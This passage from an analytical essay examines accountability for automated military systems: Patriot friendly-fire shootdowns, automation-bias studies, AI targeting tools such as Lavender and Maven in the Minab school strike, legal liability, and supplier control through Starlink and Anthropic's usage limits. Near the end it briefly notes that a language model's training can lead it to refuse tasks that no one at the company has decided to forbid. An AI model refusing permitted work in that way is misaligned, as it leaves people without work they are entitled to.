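Riggs also reports two cases in which people prevented further harm. Officers at a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the symbol for the other F/A-18 in White's flight change to that of a missile. They had orders to launch but more time to examine the data, and they held their fire. The next day, the battery whose missiles had killed White lost contact with the command post while its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. Its officers had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted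 the display. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

The Army had warnings before the invasion. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. That February, Riggs was at a command post in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, which makes Patriot, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

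### Who answered for the deaths

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but that its public summary did not explain how. Central Command decided against disciplinary action. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not want any either, saying, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible."

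Sparrow's responsibility gap does not fit this case well, because the danger was foreseeable. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 warning the Army about its plans for automatic mode. More than a decade later, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. Under Simpson and Müller's argument about negligence, responsibility would lie with those who chose the operating mode, wrote the criteria and shortened the training after 1991. The British inquiry listed the criteria and the training among the contributory factors, but that list does not assign responsibility to anyone in particular.

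The case also shows how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition can fail. The tactical director had the authority to control the weapon but did not understand at the time what the order would do.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths.

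The panel attributed the attacks on friendly forces to three problems. The encrypted IFF mode worked very badly, as many exercises had shown. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

A small error rate can cause many false alarms under those conditions. Suppose the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile on one flight in 1,000. That produces 41 false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so 82% of the missile symbols are wrong. Even with one error in 10,000 flights, nearly a third would be wrong. These error rates are hypothetical, but Riggs reports that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war. Crews must have held fire on nearly all of them, although some tracks may have vanished before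 anyone had to decide.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended repairing the IFF system and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. These last two measures have the advantage of not depending on a crew to notice a rare error.

### What changed

The quickest change after White's death was that the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because crews often have too little time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. By luck, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot launches when Hawley wrote in 2017.

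The U.S. Army added satellite radio links at battalion level and improved the software that classifies tracks and matches them with other units' tracks, according to its *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). Britain's review of the Tornado's loss recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

Crews also began to train on incidents like those of 2003 and to question the computer's classifications. Hawley considers this progress but not enough, because the Army did not lengthen training much and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. Similar errors kept appearing in tests, especially when events departed from the script. American rules already required "positive human control" over such systems, but in his experience this could mean little more than a "warm body" at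 the controls.

Even a well-trained crew would have trouble monitoring the system. An Army general who asked for help after the shootdowns described a crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert while nothing happens. They also lose track of a situation that a machine is handling, and need time to catch up when they have to take over. Hawley therefore thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automatic system reliably.

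The Navy had a similar accident in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The accident alone does not show that automation was to blame.

### Experiments on checking a machine

Automation bias also appears in experiments outside air defence, but it seems to vary a good deal. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in uncertain images and decide whether to kill. A robot then gave its opinion. Its disagreement was random, but participants reversed their decisions in most cases where it disagreed, which made them less accurate. It made no difference whether the robot was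 physically present or on a screen, although participants trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike one.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had only seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

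People changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 19% among those least familiar with AI, 29% among those moderately familiar and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to trust AI but not enough to know its limits.

Army cadets changed their answers less often. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 West Point cadets, who took the same test in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

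| | West Point cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, perhaps because of their military education. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians scored close to the 50% they would get by guessing, and somebody who is guessing has little reason to stick to an answer. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries.

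A 2025 field study of military ethical dilemmas, *Robots in the moral loop*, found more distrust. Participants who received advice from a robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none reported following it blindly. But people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. They are also more likely to have their own views about a moral dilemma than about a blurred image.

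These results apply only partly to Patriot crews. Crews have much more training than the participants and know that a mistake can kill. But the participants in the aircraft tests looked at the evidence and gave their own answer before they heard the machine's. The crew that shot down the Tornado never saw the aircraft. They started from the computer's symbol and, without a good link to headquarters, had little to compare it with.

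People may find it especially hard to check a machine that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This may help explain why the officers of the battery that killed White, who had just seen the system fail, ignored 15 missile symbols the next day. If the missiles had been real, the officers' distrust could have led to many more deaths.

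### When people are too slow or wrong

Far more people have probably died because operators distrusted a machine than died in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence and its operators, covers the Vincennes and Patriot cases and the shootdowns of two other airliners, over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

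People make similar mistakes with much simpler weapons. CNA found that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In 2011, for example, American soldiers expecting an attack fired on four girls cutting grass with sickles, whom they mistook for people preparing a fighting position. By CNA's count, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003, and most of those incidents did not involve Patriot.

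Automatic fire is also sometimes the only defence that is fast enough. CNA cites supersonic sea-skimming missiles, which leave a ship very little time to react. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that people approving each shot could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. In such attacks, an operator's lack of trust in the machine could be as dangerous as excessive trust.

Firing can be justified even when the display is usually wrong. Suppose a real missile would kill 20 soldiers, while firing at a false track would kill one pilot. If the interceptor always works, firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that the track is real exceeds one in 21, or about 5%. That chance was 18% in the earlier example, which had 41 false alarms and nine real missiles. A crew with no time to learn more should therefore fire, even though the track will usually be false. Telling such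 a crew to be more sceptical would not help much, but giving it another half-minute or a look at the track's speed might help.

For the same reason, CNA argues that human control should extend well beyond the moment of firing. Before White took off, planners had decided where to put the Patriot batteries and had not set up corridors for returning aircraft. They did not have to make those decisions in seconds. Commanders can also decide in advance when to allow automatic fire, for example only during a large missile attack and only while friendly aircraft keep out of the area. They would still accept some risk to any pilot who strayed into the area, but they would have time to ask the Air Force who was flying that night.

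## Software that proposes targets in Gaza and Iran

Officers who plan air strikes usually have more time than the Patriot crews of 2003, who had seconds or minutes to judge a symbol on a screen. The officers' decision-support software can recommend targets but cannot fire at them. Israeli intelligence officers say that one such system, Lavender, marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. US forces used another, the Maven Smart System, in their 2026 war with Iran. On the first day of that war, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

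### From data to a strike

Armed forces went through much the same steps before they had AI, but software can now do part of each one.

1. Software combines what is known about a place or person, such as satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and informants' reports.
2. A program scores the place or person by how closely the data match a stored profile, which might describe a rocket launcher or a militant's pattern of phone calls.
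3. The program or an analyst nominates a target, often with a priority.
4. Planners match a weapon to the target and estimate how many civilians the attack would kill.
5. Lawyers advise on whether the attack would be legal, and a commander approves or rejects it.
6. After the strike, analysts assess the damage, decide whether to recommend another attack, and may discover that an earlier step went wrong.

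Later steps in targeting often fail to correct a mistake in the first. If a database lists a school as a barracks, planners will choose a weapon that suits a barracks and estimate civilian deaths as if the building were one, and the lawyer will then receive a file that describes a lawful attack.

Marta Bo, an expert on the law of war crimes, points out in the Harvard National Security Journal that these systems work much like autonomous weapons up to the order to attack, because both match sensor data against stored target profiles. She adds that a state could later remove the person from such a system. The difference between the two therefore depends on the fifth step, and on how much the people at that step know and how long they have to decide.

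### Lavender

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet critical of the occupation, published their account in April 2024.

The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned the features of known militants and looked for other people who shared them. Bo notes that one such feature was changing phone numbers regularly. Militants do this to avoid surveillance, but in wartime many other people lose their phones or borrow someone else's.

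By this account, Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians at its peak. Roughly two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists. If that 10% error rate held throughout, Lavender marked about 3,700 people wrongly. The officers said that people marked wrongly included police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name.

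The length of the list depended on the minimum score the army chose, and an average error rate can hide the effect of changing that minimum. Suppose that 5% of the 10,000 people with the highest scores are wrongly marked, and 15% of the next 10,000. If the army lowers the minimum score to include the second group, the error rate for the whole list is 10%, but the people it added are three times as likely to be wrongly marked as those already on the list.

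Bo quotes an officer who described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The armed groups have few if any women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the phone indicated a mistake. The check could not identify male civilians, so if ten out of 100 mistaken targets were women, it would remove those ten and leave the other 90.

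The officers also described decisions that people made and no software required. They said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. It used unguided bombs on these men to save expensive bombs, often attacked them at home, and stopped assessing the damage afterwards to save time. Without those assessments, the army would have had trouble learning how often Lavender was wrong.

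The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said analysts must examine each target independently and that officers weigh the expected civilian harm for each strike.

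The descriptions of the software are partly compatible, since a database that cross-references sources can also rank people. But they conflict on whether analysts routinely examined other evidence. Computer logs of what each analyst opened, and for how long, could help settle this if the army kept them and let outsiders read them. For now, the figures of 37,000, 10% and 20 seconds rest on detailed anonymous testimony from several people, which nobody outside the army can check.

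### How long a review takes

If software proposes 1,000 targets, one person spending 20 seconds on each can review them all in under six hours. At 30 minutes each, the review takes 500 hours, or an eight-hour shift for 63 people.

| Time per target | Total for 1,000 targets | People needed for one eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 63 |

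Sixty-three people, a small number for an army, could review 37,000 names in about 37 days, spending 30 minutes on each. If officers in Gaza really spent 20 seconds on a name, it was probably because their commanders wanted targets faster or had other work for their analysts.

Longer reviews help only if reviewers have something to compare with the software's answer. An analyst who spends half an hour rereading the data that produced the score will probably agree with it, partly because of automation bias. It would be better to give some reviewers the raw intelligence and have them judge the target before seeing the score. Commanders would also have to track how often reviewers reject a target. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is really checking. Adding a few deliberately false nominations would help commanders tell which.

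### Maven in the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The project led to the Maven Smart System, a much broader platform developed by the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and speeds up targeting. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore also said that, in an exercise, software that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon had frequently done worse than people.

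Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Maven again for the opening attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials said staff entered candidate targets into Maven, which returned recommendations for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

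The officials' account is good evidence that Maven helped choose targets in this war, but it does not establish how many of the 1,000 came from Maven's recommendations, or how many Maven would have left out.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Those buildings were a lawful military target, as the legal journal Just Security notes in its analysis of the strike. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, according to Torpey.

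Early reports gave death tolls of at least 165 (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*) and at least 175 (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report*, 2026). Later counts were lower. According to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Fifteen of the children were six years old.

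American databases had listed the whole compound as a military site for years. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the planners of the strike never received the notes. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

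Staff cuts had removed another chance to catch the error. The Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

If the one remaining person had tried to check 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, they would have had 29 seconds for each. The original ten could have spent 30 minutes on each target, probably enough to find the school's website, and finished in a little over six working days. Because buildings stay in place, planners could have done these checks weeks before the attack.

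A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran investigated the strike separately and reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had gone astray, according to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com. It concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building without doing everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective. It found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

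The two investigations give slightly different reasons for choosing the building. Officials cited by Bloomberg described an old entry in a database. The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, according to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026). Both could be true if planners received a report about a commander and matched it to a building they believed was military. But reports of a person's whereabouts go out of date within hours, so planners should have checked the site again.

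### What part the software played

The error predated the war. According to the officials, people entered a wrong description of the site into a database and failed to correct it, and Maven then processed the site along with the other candidates and recommended it. There is no public evidence that image recognition mistook the school for a barracks, or that Maven identified the site from raw data.

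Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had relied on Maven too much, expecting it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is unclear why, since nobody has shown that the system was supposed to do this. Some users apparently took the absence of a warning as reassurance, which would be a form of automation bias. It differs from the form seen in Patriot cases such as the Tornado's, where the crew died because soldiers believed a wrong symbol.

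Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically possible, though this does not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

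The Minab strike might have happened even without Maven, because the wrong label would still have been there. Americans have made a very similar mistake with much older methods. In 1999 US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that the CIA had used a faulty method to locate the arms agency and that databases still showed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts, but the attack went ahead. In March 2026, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the Minab strike probably reflected a human error common in wartime.

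Maven could still have made the error more likely to kill people. It shortened the time spent on each target and made it easier to list 1,000 of them, and those who wanted an overwhelming first day used that speed to hit more targets rather than to check each one for longer. But the pace came from a political demand, and the cuts to the civilian-harm teams would have weakened a manual process too. The officials cited bad intelligence and outdated images as well as overreliance on Maven, and nothing published so far shows how much each contributed.

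In a separate American case, AI did create the error. According to Torpey, a special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely stated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Correcting the databases would have prevented the strike in Minab, but it would not stop a chatbot from inventing a cargo, so someone has to check where such a claim came from.

### A report that stayed closed

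US officials knew within hours that they had hit the school. Central Command then ordered a "15-6", an administrative investigation that can lead to disciplinary action, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The findings reached Central Command in April. An official explained the subsequent delay by saying the failures went back years and involved several layers, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

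President Trump first blamed Iran for the school strike. In May, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, accepted that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg story.

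Publishing the Minab report might not answer every question. A study of more than 200 such investigations into civilian harm found numerous shortcomings, according to two researchers who took part in it and wrote about it for Just Security. But without the report, outsiders have to rely on anonymous officials for accounts of Maven's role, and those officials may have reasons to blame a contractor or each other.

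### Operators and commanders

The law of war crimes mostly punishes people who intend harm or know they are causing it. An operator who honestly believes a school is a barracks does not intend to attack a school, so a court would probably acquit the operator unless it accepted recklessness as enough to convict.

An operator who approves Lavender's names in 20 seconds is in a weaker position. If the +972 account is right, the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong. An operator who also knew this could not tell which names were wrong, and so could hardly claim to be sure of any of them. The law requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, though lawyers disagree about how much doubt is needed for the rule to apply.

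Commanders who set up the procedure can know more than any operator. Suppose they approve a rule under which officers attack 100 people from the list, each with an independent 10% chance of being a civilian. The chance that all 100 are militants is about one in 38,000. They can therefore be practically certain that following the rule will kill civilians whom nobody meant to target, even though nobody can name one in advance. Every large bombing campaign involves some mistakes, but the law also requires commanders to do what is feasible to verify each target, and this arithmetic suggests that much more was feasible.

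Command responsibility, the usual legal basis for prosecuting senior officers, fits these cases poorly. It makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known of crimes by subordinates and failed to prevent or punish them. If the operator made an honest mistake, there is no crime to prevent or punish, and a program cannot be the guilty subordinate. A prosecutor would do better to charge the commander directly for ordering attacks under a procedure the commander knew was inadequate.

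The UN mission on Iran applied a broader test of guilt than some courts would. It held that the United States had acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", because the country was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in such cases, but the International Criminal Court's treaty generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined that court.

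It would also be hard to identify a single reckless person in the Minab case. The analyst who noticed the changes did not choose the target, and the people who did had not seen the notes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires somebody who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. That condition seems to have failed here without any machine acting unpredictably. A planner who did not know about the school might still have been reckless in approving the site while aware that nobody had checked it for years. Any sworn statements in the 15-6 investigation would be the place to look for such a person.

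### Heller and Bo on honest mistakes

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international criminal law, thinks that critics of autonomous weapons hold them to an unfair standard. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he points out that human soldiers also kill civilians by mistake and usually face no punishment. A soldier who fires at a car because he genuinely believes it is an enemy tank has not committed a war crime. If nobody is criminally responsible when a machine makes the same mistake, Heller sees no loss of accountability. He would worry only if machines made such cases more common, and he expects them to become rarer, because machines do not panic, seek revenge or cling to a first impression. This is also an answer to Sparrow, who treated unpunished deaths as a reason to reject the weapons altogether.

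Bo accepts that people have these weaknesses and that the law already leaves many deaths unpunished. But she rejects the comparison between people and machines, because most armed forces plan to use the two together. People label the training data and choose which features count as suspicious, and the software's output then shapes what other people see and decide. A wrong strike often results from several linked errors, so it makes little sense to ask whether the human or the machine was more accurate.

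Nobody has the data needed to support Heller's prediction, either. Bo notes that good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and that a machine's accuracy in a test may not carry over to a new battlefield. States have not agreed what error rate would make a weapon unlawful. A high score for recognising objects also would not measure how well a machine judges whether a particular person is surrendering, or whether an attack would cause too much civilian harm.

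They disagree more sharply about the deaths that already go unpunished. Heller uses these deaths as a baseline, while Bo thinks they partly reflect choices, such as laws aimed at intended harm and governments' unwillingness to investigate. Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of how a strike can kill civilians while everyone involved feels blameless, because the targeting officer blames the commander's pressure and the commander blames the intelligence. Software gives them one more thing to blame. The wrong person may also be blamed. Studies of aviation accidents found that pilots continued to be blamed even as automatic systems took over more of the flying, and an operator with 20 seconds per target could be in the same position.

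Heller's test is better for deciding whether a state should adopt a system, because one that really reduced civilian deaths would be worth having even if nobody went to prison for the deaths that still occurred. But the Minab case supports Bo's description of how errors arise. An investigator who checked only whether Maven had malfunctioned would find nothing wrong with it, and one who checked only whether the planners had acted in good faith might clear them too.

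### States and developers

Holding the state responsible is easier because nobody has to find a guilty individual. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has joined, a state must pay compensation if it breaks the rules of war. It is also responsible for everything its armed forces do, whether an officer relied on a colleague, a database or a program.

This is hard to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority, and national courts usually refuse to judge military operations. Families of people killed on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down in 1988 sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the whole case because the law protects the government from claims over combat and the court extended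 that protection to the manufacturers.

A family from Minab that sued Palantir would probably face the same obstacle. The company could also argue that it never promised to check the data, and two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. The argument for shielding developers is reasonable up to a point, because a company cannot control what an army puts into its software. It is weaker if the company knows that users trust the software to do something it cannot do and fails to tell them. There is no public evidence that Palantir knew this about Maven, although several former senior officers now work for the company, some of them with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters. (Suppliers can also limit how armed forces use their products, but that power does little for people whom a strike has already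 harmed.)

Before the next war, procurement officials could write contracts that state which checks the software does and does not perform. The contracts could also require the supplier to display the age of the intelligence beside each target, and make the supplier liable to the government if a promised check fails.

### Paying without proof of fault

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed *war torts*, under which a state would have to compensate civilians for harm even if nobody committed a crime. In a stricter version, the state would pay for lawful strikes as well. Victims would have to prove that the state's attack harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. This would cover honest mistakes, which criminal law leaves out, and victims would not have to find out how secret software worked.

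The United States has made such payments voluntarily. In 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on the airliner, without accepting legal liability. The rate was $300,000 for each victim who earned a wage and $150,000 for each who did not. At those rates, compensation for the 157 deaths in Minab would total $28.65 million, counting all 34 adults as earners and without adjusting for inflation since 1996. After the Belgrade bombing, the United States paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured. The CIA also dismissed one officer and disciplined six others, so compensation need not replace punishment.

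A duty to pay would give armed forces a financial reason to keep their data up to date. The incentive would be weak if the money came from the national treasury, because those who cut the civilian-harm teams would not notice the cost. Charging the command that carried out the strike would strengthen the incentive, but might also encourage that command to deny or undercount deaths. Some critics fear that a fixed price would turn killing civilians into an ordinary expense. For a country that spends billions on a war, $28.65 million is small, which is an argument for higher payments or for combining them with disciplinary action.

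Even a scheme of this kind would require establishing whose weapon was used. The UN mission found that the United States had also carried out an indiscriminate strike on a sports hall in the Iranian town of Lamerd, probably with a new American missile. According to Anzalone, the United States denies making that strike, so families there would first need access to wreckage, flight records or other evidence that does not depend on the attacker's word.

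## Suppliers that can restrict or cut off a military's systems

*Supplier control* is a company's power to limit, change or cut off a system that a military depends on. A company can exercise it through a network, a software update, a contract, a repair manual or the training of an AI model. Palantir says the government was responsible for the data in Maven, but many suppliers keep more power over what they have sold than this would imply for Palantir.

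A supplier can restrict a military's systems fastest by cutting off network access. A company that runs a service can stop it within minutes for one customer, one area or everybody, and its government may be able to make it do so. In March 2025, when the United States suspended intelligence support for Ukraine, it also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that distributed satellite images from the American company Maxar.

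Withholding updates does harm more slowly. The equipment still works, but it becomes less effective as the enemy learns to jam it. Withholding repair data takes even longer to have an effect. Without the maker's drawings, manuals and diagnostic software, mechanics can keep a machine running only until it has a fault they cannot fix. The US Government Accountability Office has reported that the Pentagon lacks much of the technical data it would need to maintain its F-35 fighters without the contractors.

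A supplier enforces licence terms by going to court or declining to renew the contract, because the terms themselves do not physically prevent a customer from breaking them. In 2018, Google chose not to renew its Project Maven contract after its staff protested. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic to that conflict.

The newest way a supplier can restrict a military's systems is through the training of a language model. Training may cause the model to refuse a task that nobody at the company has made a decision about. The user may discover the restriction only when it stops the work, and the company cannot list every request the model would refuse.

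### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink is the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, to provide Starlink, and Ukraine had service within hours. It soon carried drone video, artillery coordinates and orders along the front.

That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. The drones lost their connection and washed ashore. According to Walter Isaacson, coverage near the coast had never been on, and Musk had refused an urgent request to extend it. This corrected Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, which said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off. Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and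 that American sanctions prevented the company from serving Crimea without the US government's approval.

SpaceX may also have cut off places that already had coverage. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during the Ukrainian counteroffensive of autumn 2022. According to its sources, at least a hundred terminals went offline, drone crews lost their video, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed. Ukraine recaptured the town a few weeks later. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it.

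Withdrawing coverage is more disruptive at the front than refusing it from the start, because commanders can plan around a boundary they know about. If the boundary moves during an attack, soldiers left outside it lose their radio link, and nobody they can reach has the authority to restore it.

In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, because it had never meant the service to be used as a weapon. She did not describe the steps. They did not stop all drone use, since Ukrainian bomber and sea drones kept using Starlink.

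In 2022 SpaceX asked the Pentagon to take over the cost of Starlink in Ukraine, and in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it had a contract with the company. According to Isaacson, SpaceX also sold the US military its Starshield service so that the government, not Musk, would decide how Ukraine used it. These deals moved some control from SpaceX to the US government, which helped Ukraine only while that government was friendly. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a deal on its minerals. Musk denied this.

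Poland pays for many of Ukraine's other terminals. When Musk wrote in March 2025 that the Ukrainian front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that his country paid about $50 million a year and would look elsewhere if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk then promised never to turn Starlink off. Four months later a software failure at SpaceX, which no contract or promise would have prevented, took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours. The drone commander Robert Brovdi said the whole front had lost it.

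SpaceX used the same power against Russia in early 2026. Russian units had obtained terminals through third countries and were mounting some of them on attack drones. SpaceX first blocked terminals that moved at high speed over Ukraine. It then worked with Fedorov, by then defence minister, on a list of approved terminals, and all others stopped working. Some Ukrainian units had to register dishes that volunteers had bought for them. Russian military bloggers complained of lost communications, and Ukraine retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, according to an AFP analysis of data from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute thought the Ukrainian attacks were probably exploiting the cutoff. The cutoff seems to have been a major cause of the gains, though it cannot have been the only one.

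The list gives Ukraine some control over individual terminals, which it lacked in 2022, although SpaceX still runs the system that enforces the list. Rival networks have done less to reduce Ukraine's dependence on SpaceX. Germany has paid for Ukrainian access to OneWeb, a network owned by the French company Eutelsat, but by spring 2025 Ukraine had fewer than a thousand OneWeb terminals, compared with tens of thousands for Starlink. OneWeb had roughly a tenth as many satellites as Starlink, and its terminals are bigger and more expensive. It can keep a headquarters connected but could not serve every drone crew. The European Union does not expect its own network, IRIS², to be ready until around 2030.

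### Anthropic's two limits

SpaceX's power came from running a network. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had much less practical power over the Pentagon, but its dispute with the department went further in court. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of it. (Court papers use the Defense Department's newer name, the Department of War.)

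American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and that July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms were looser than for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

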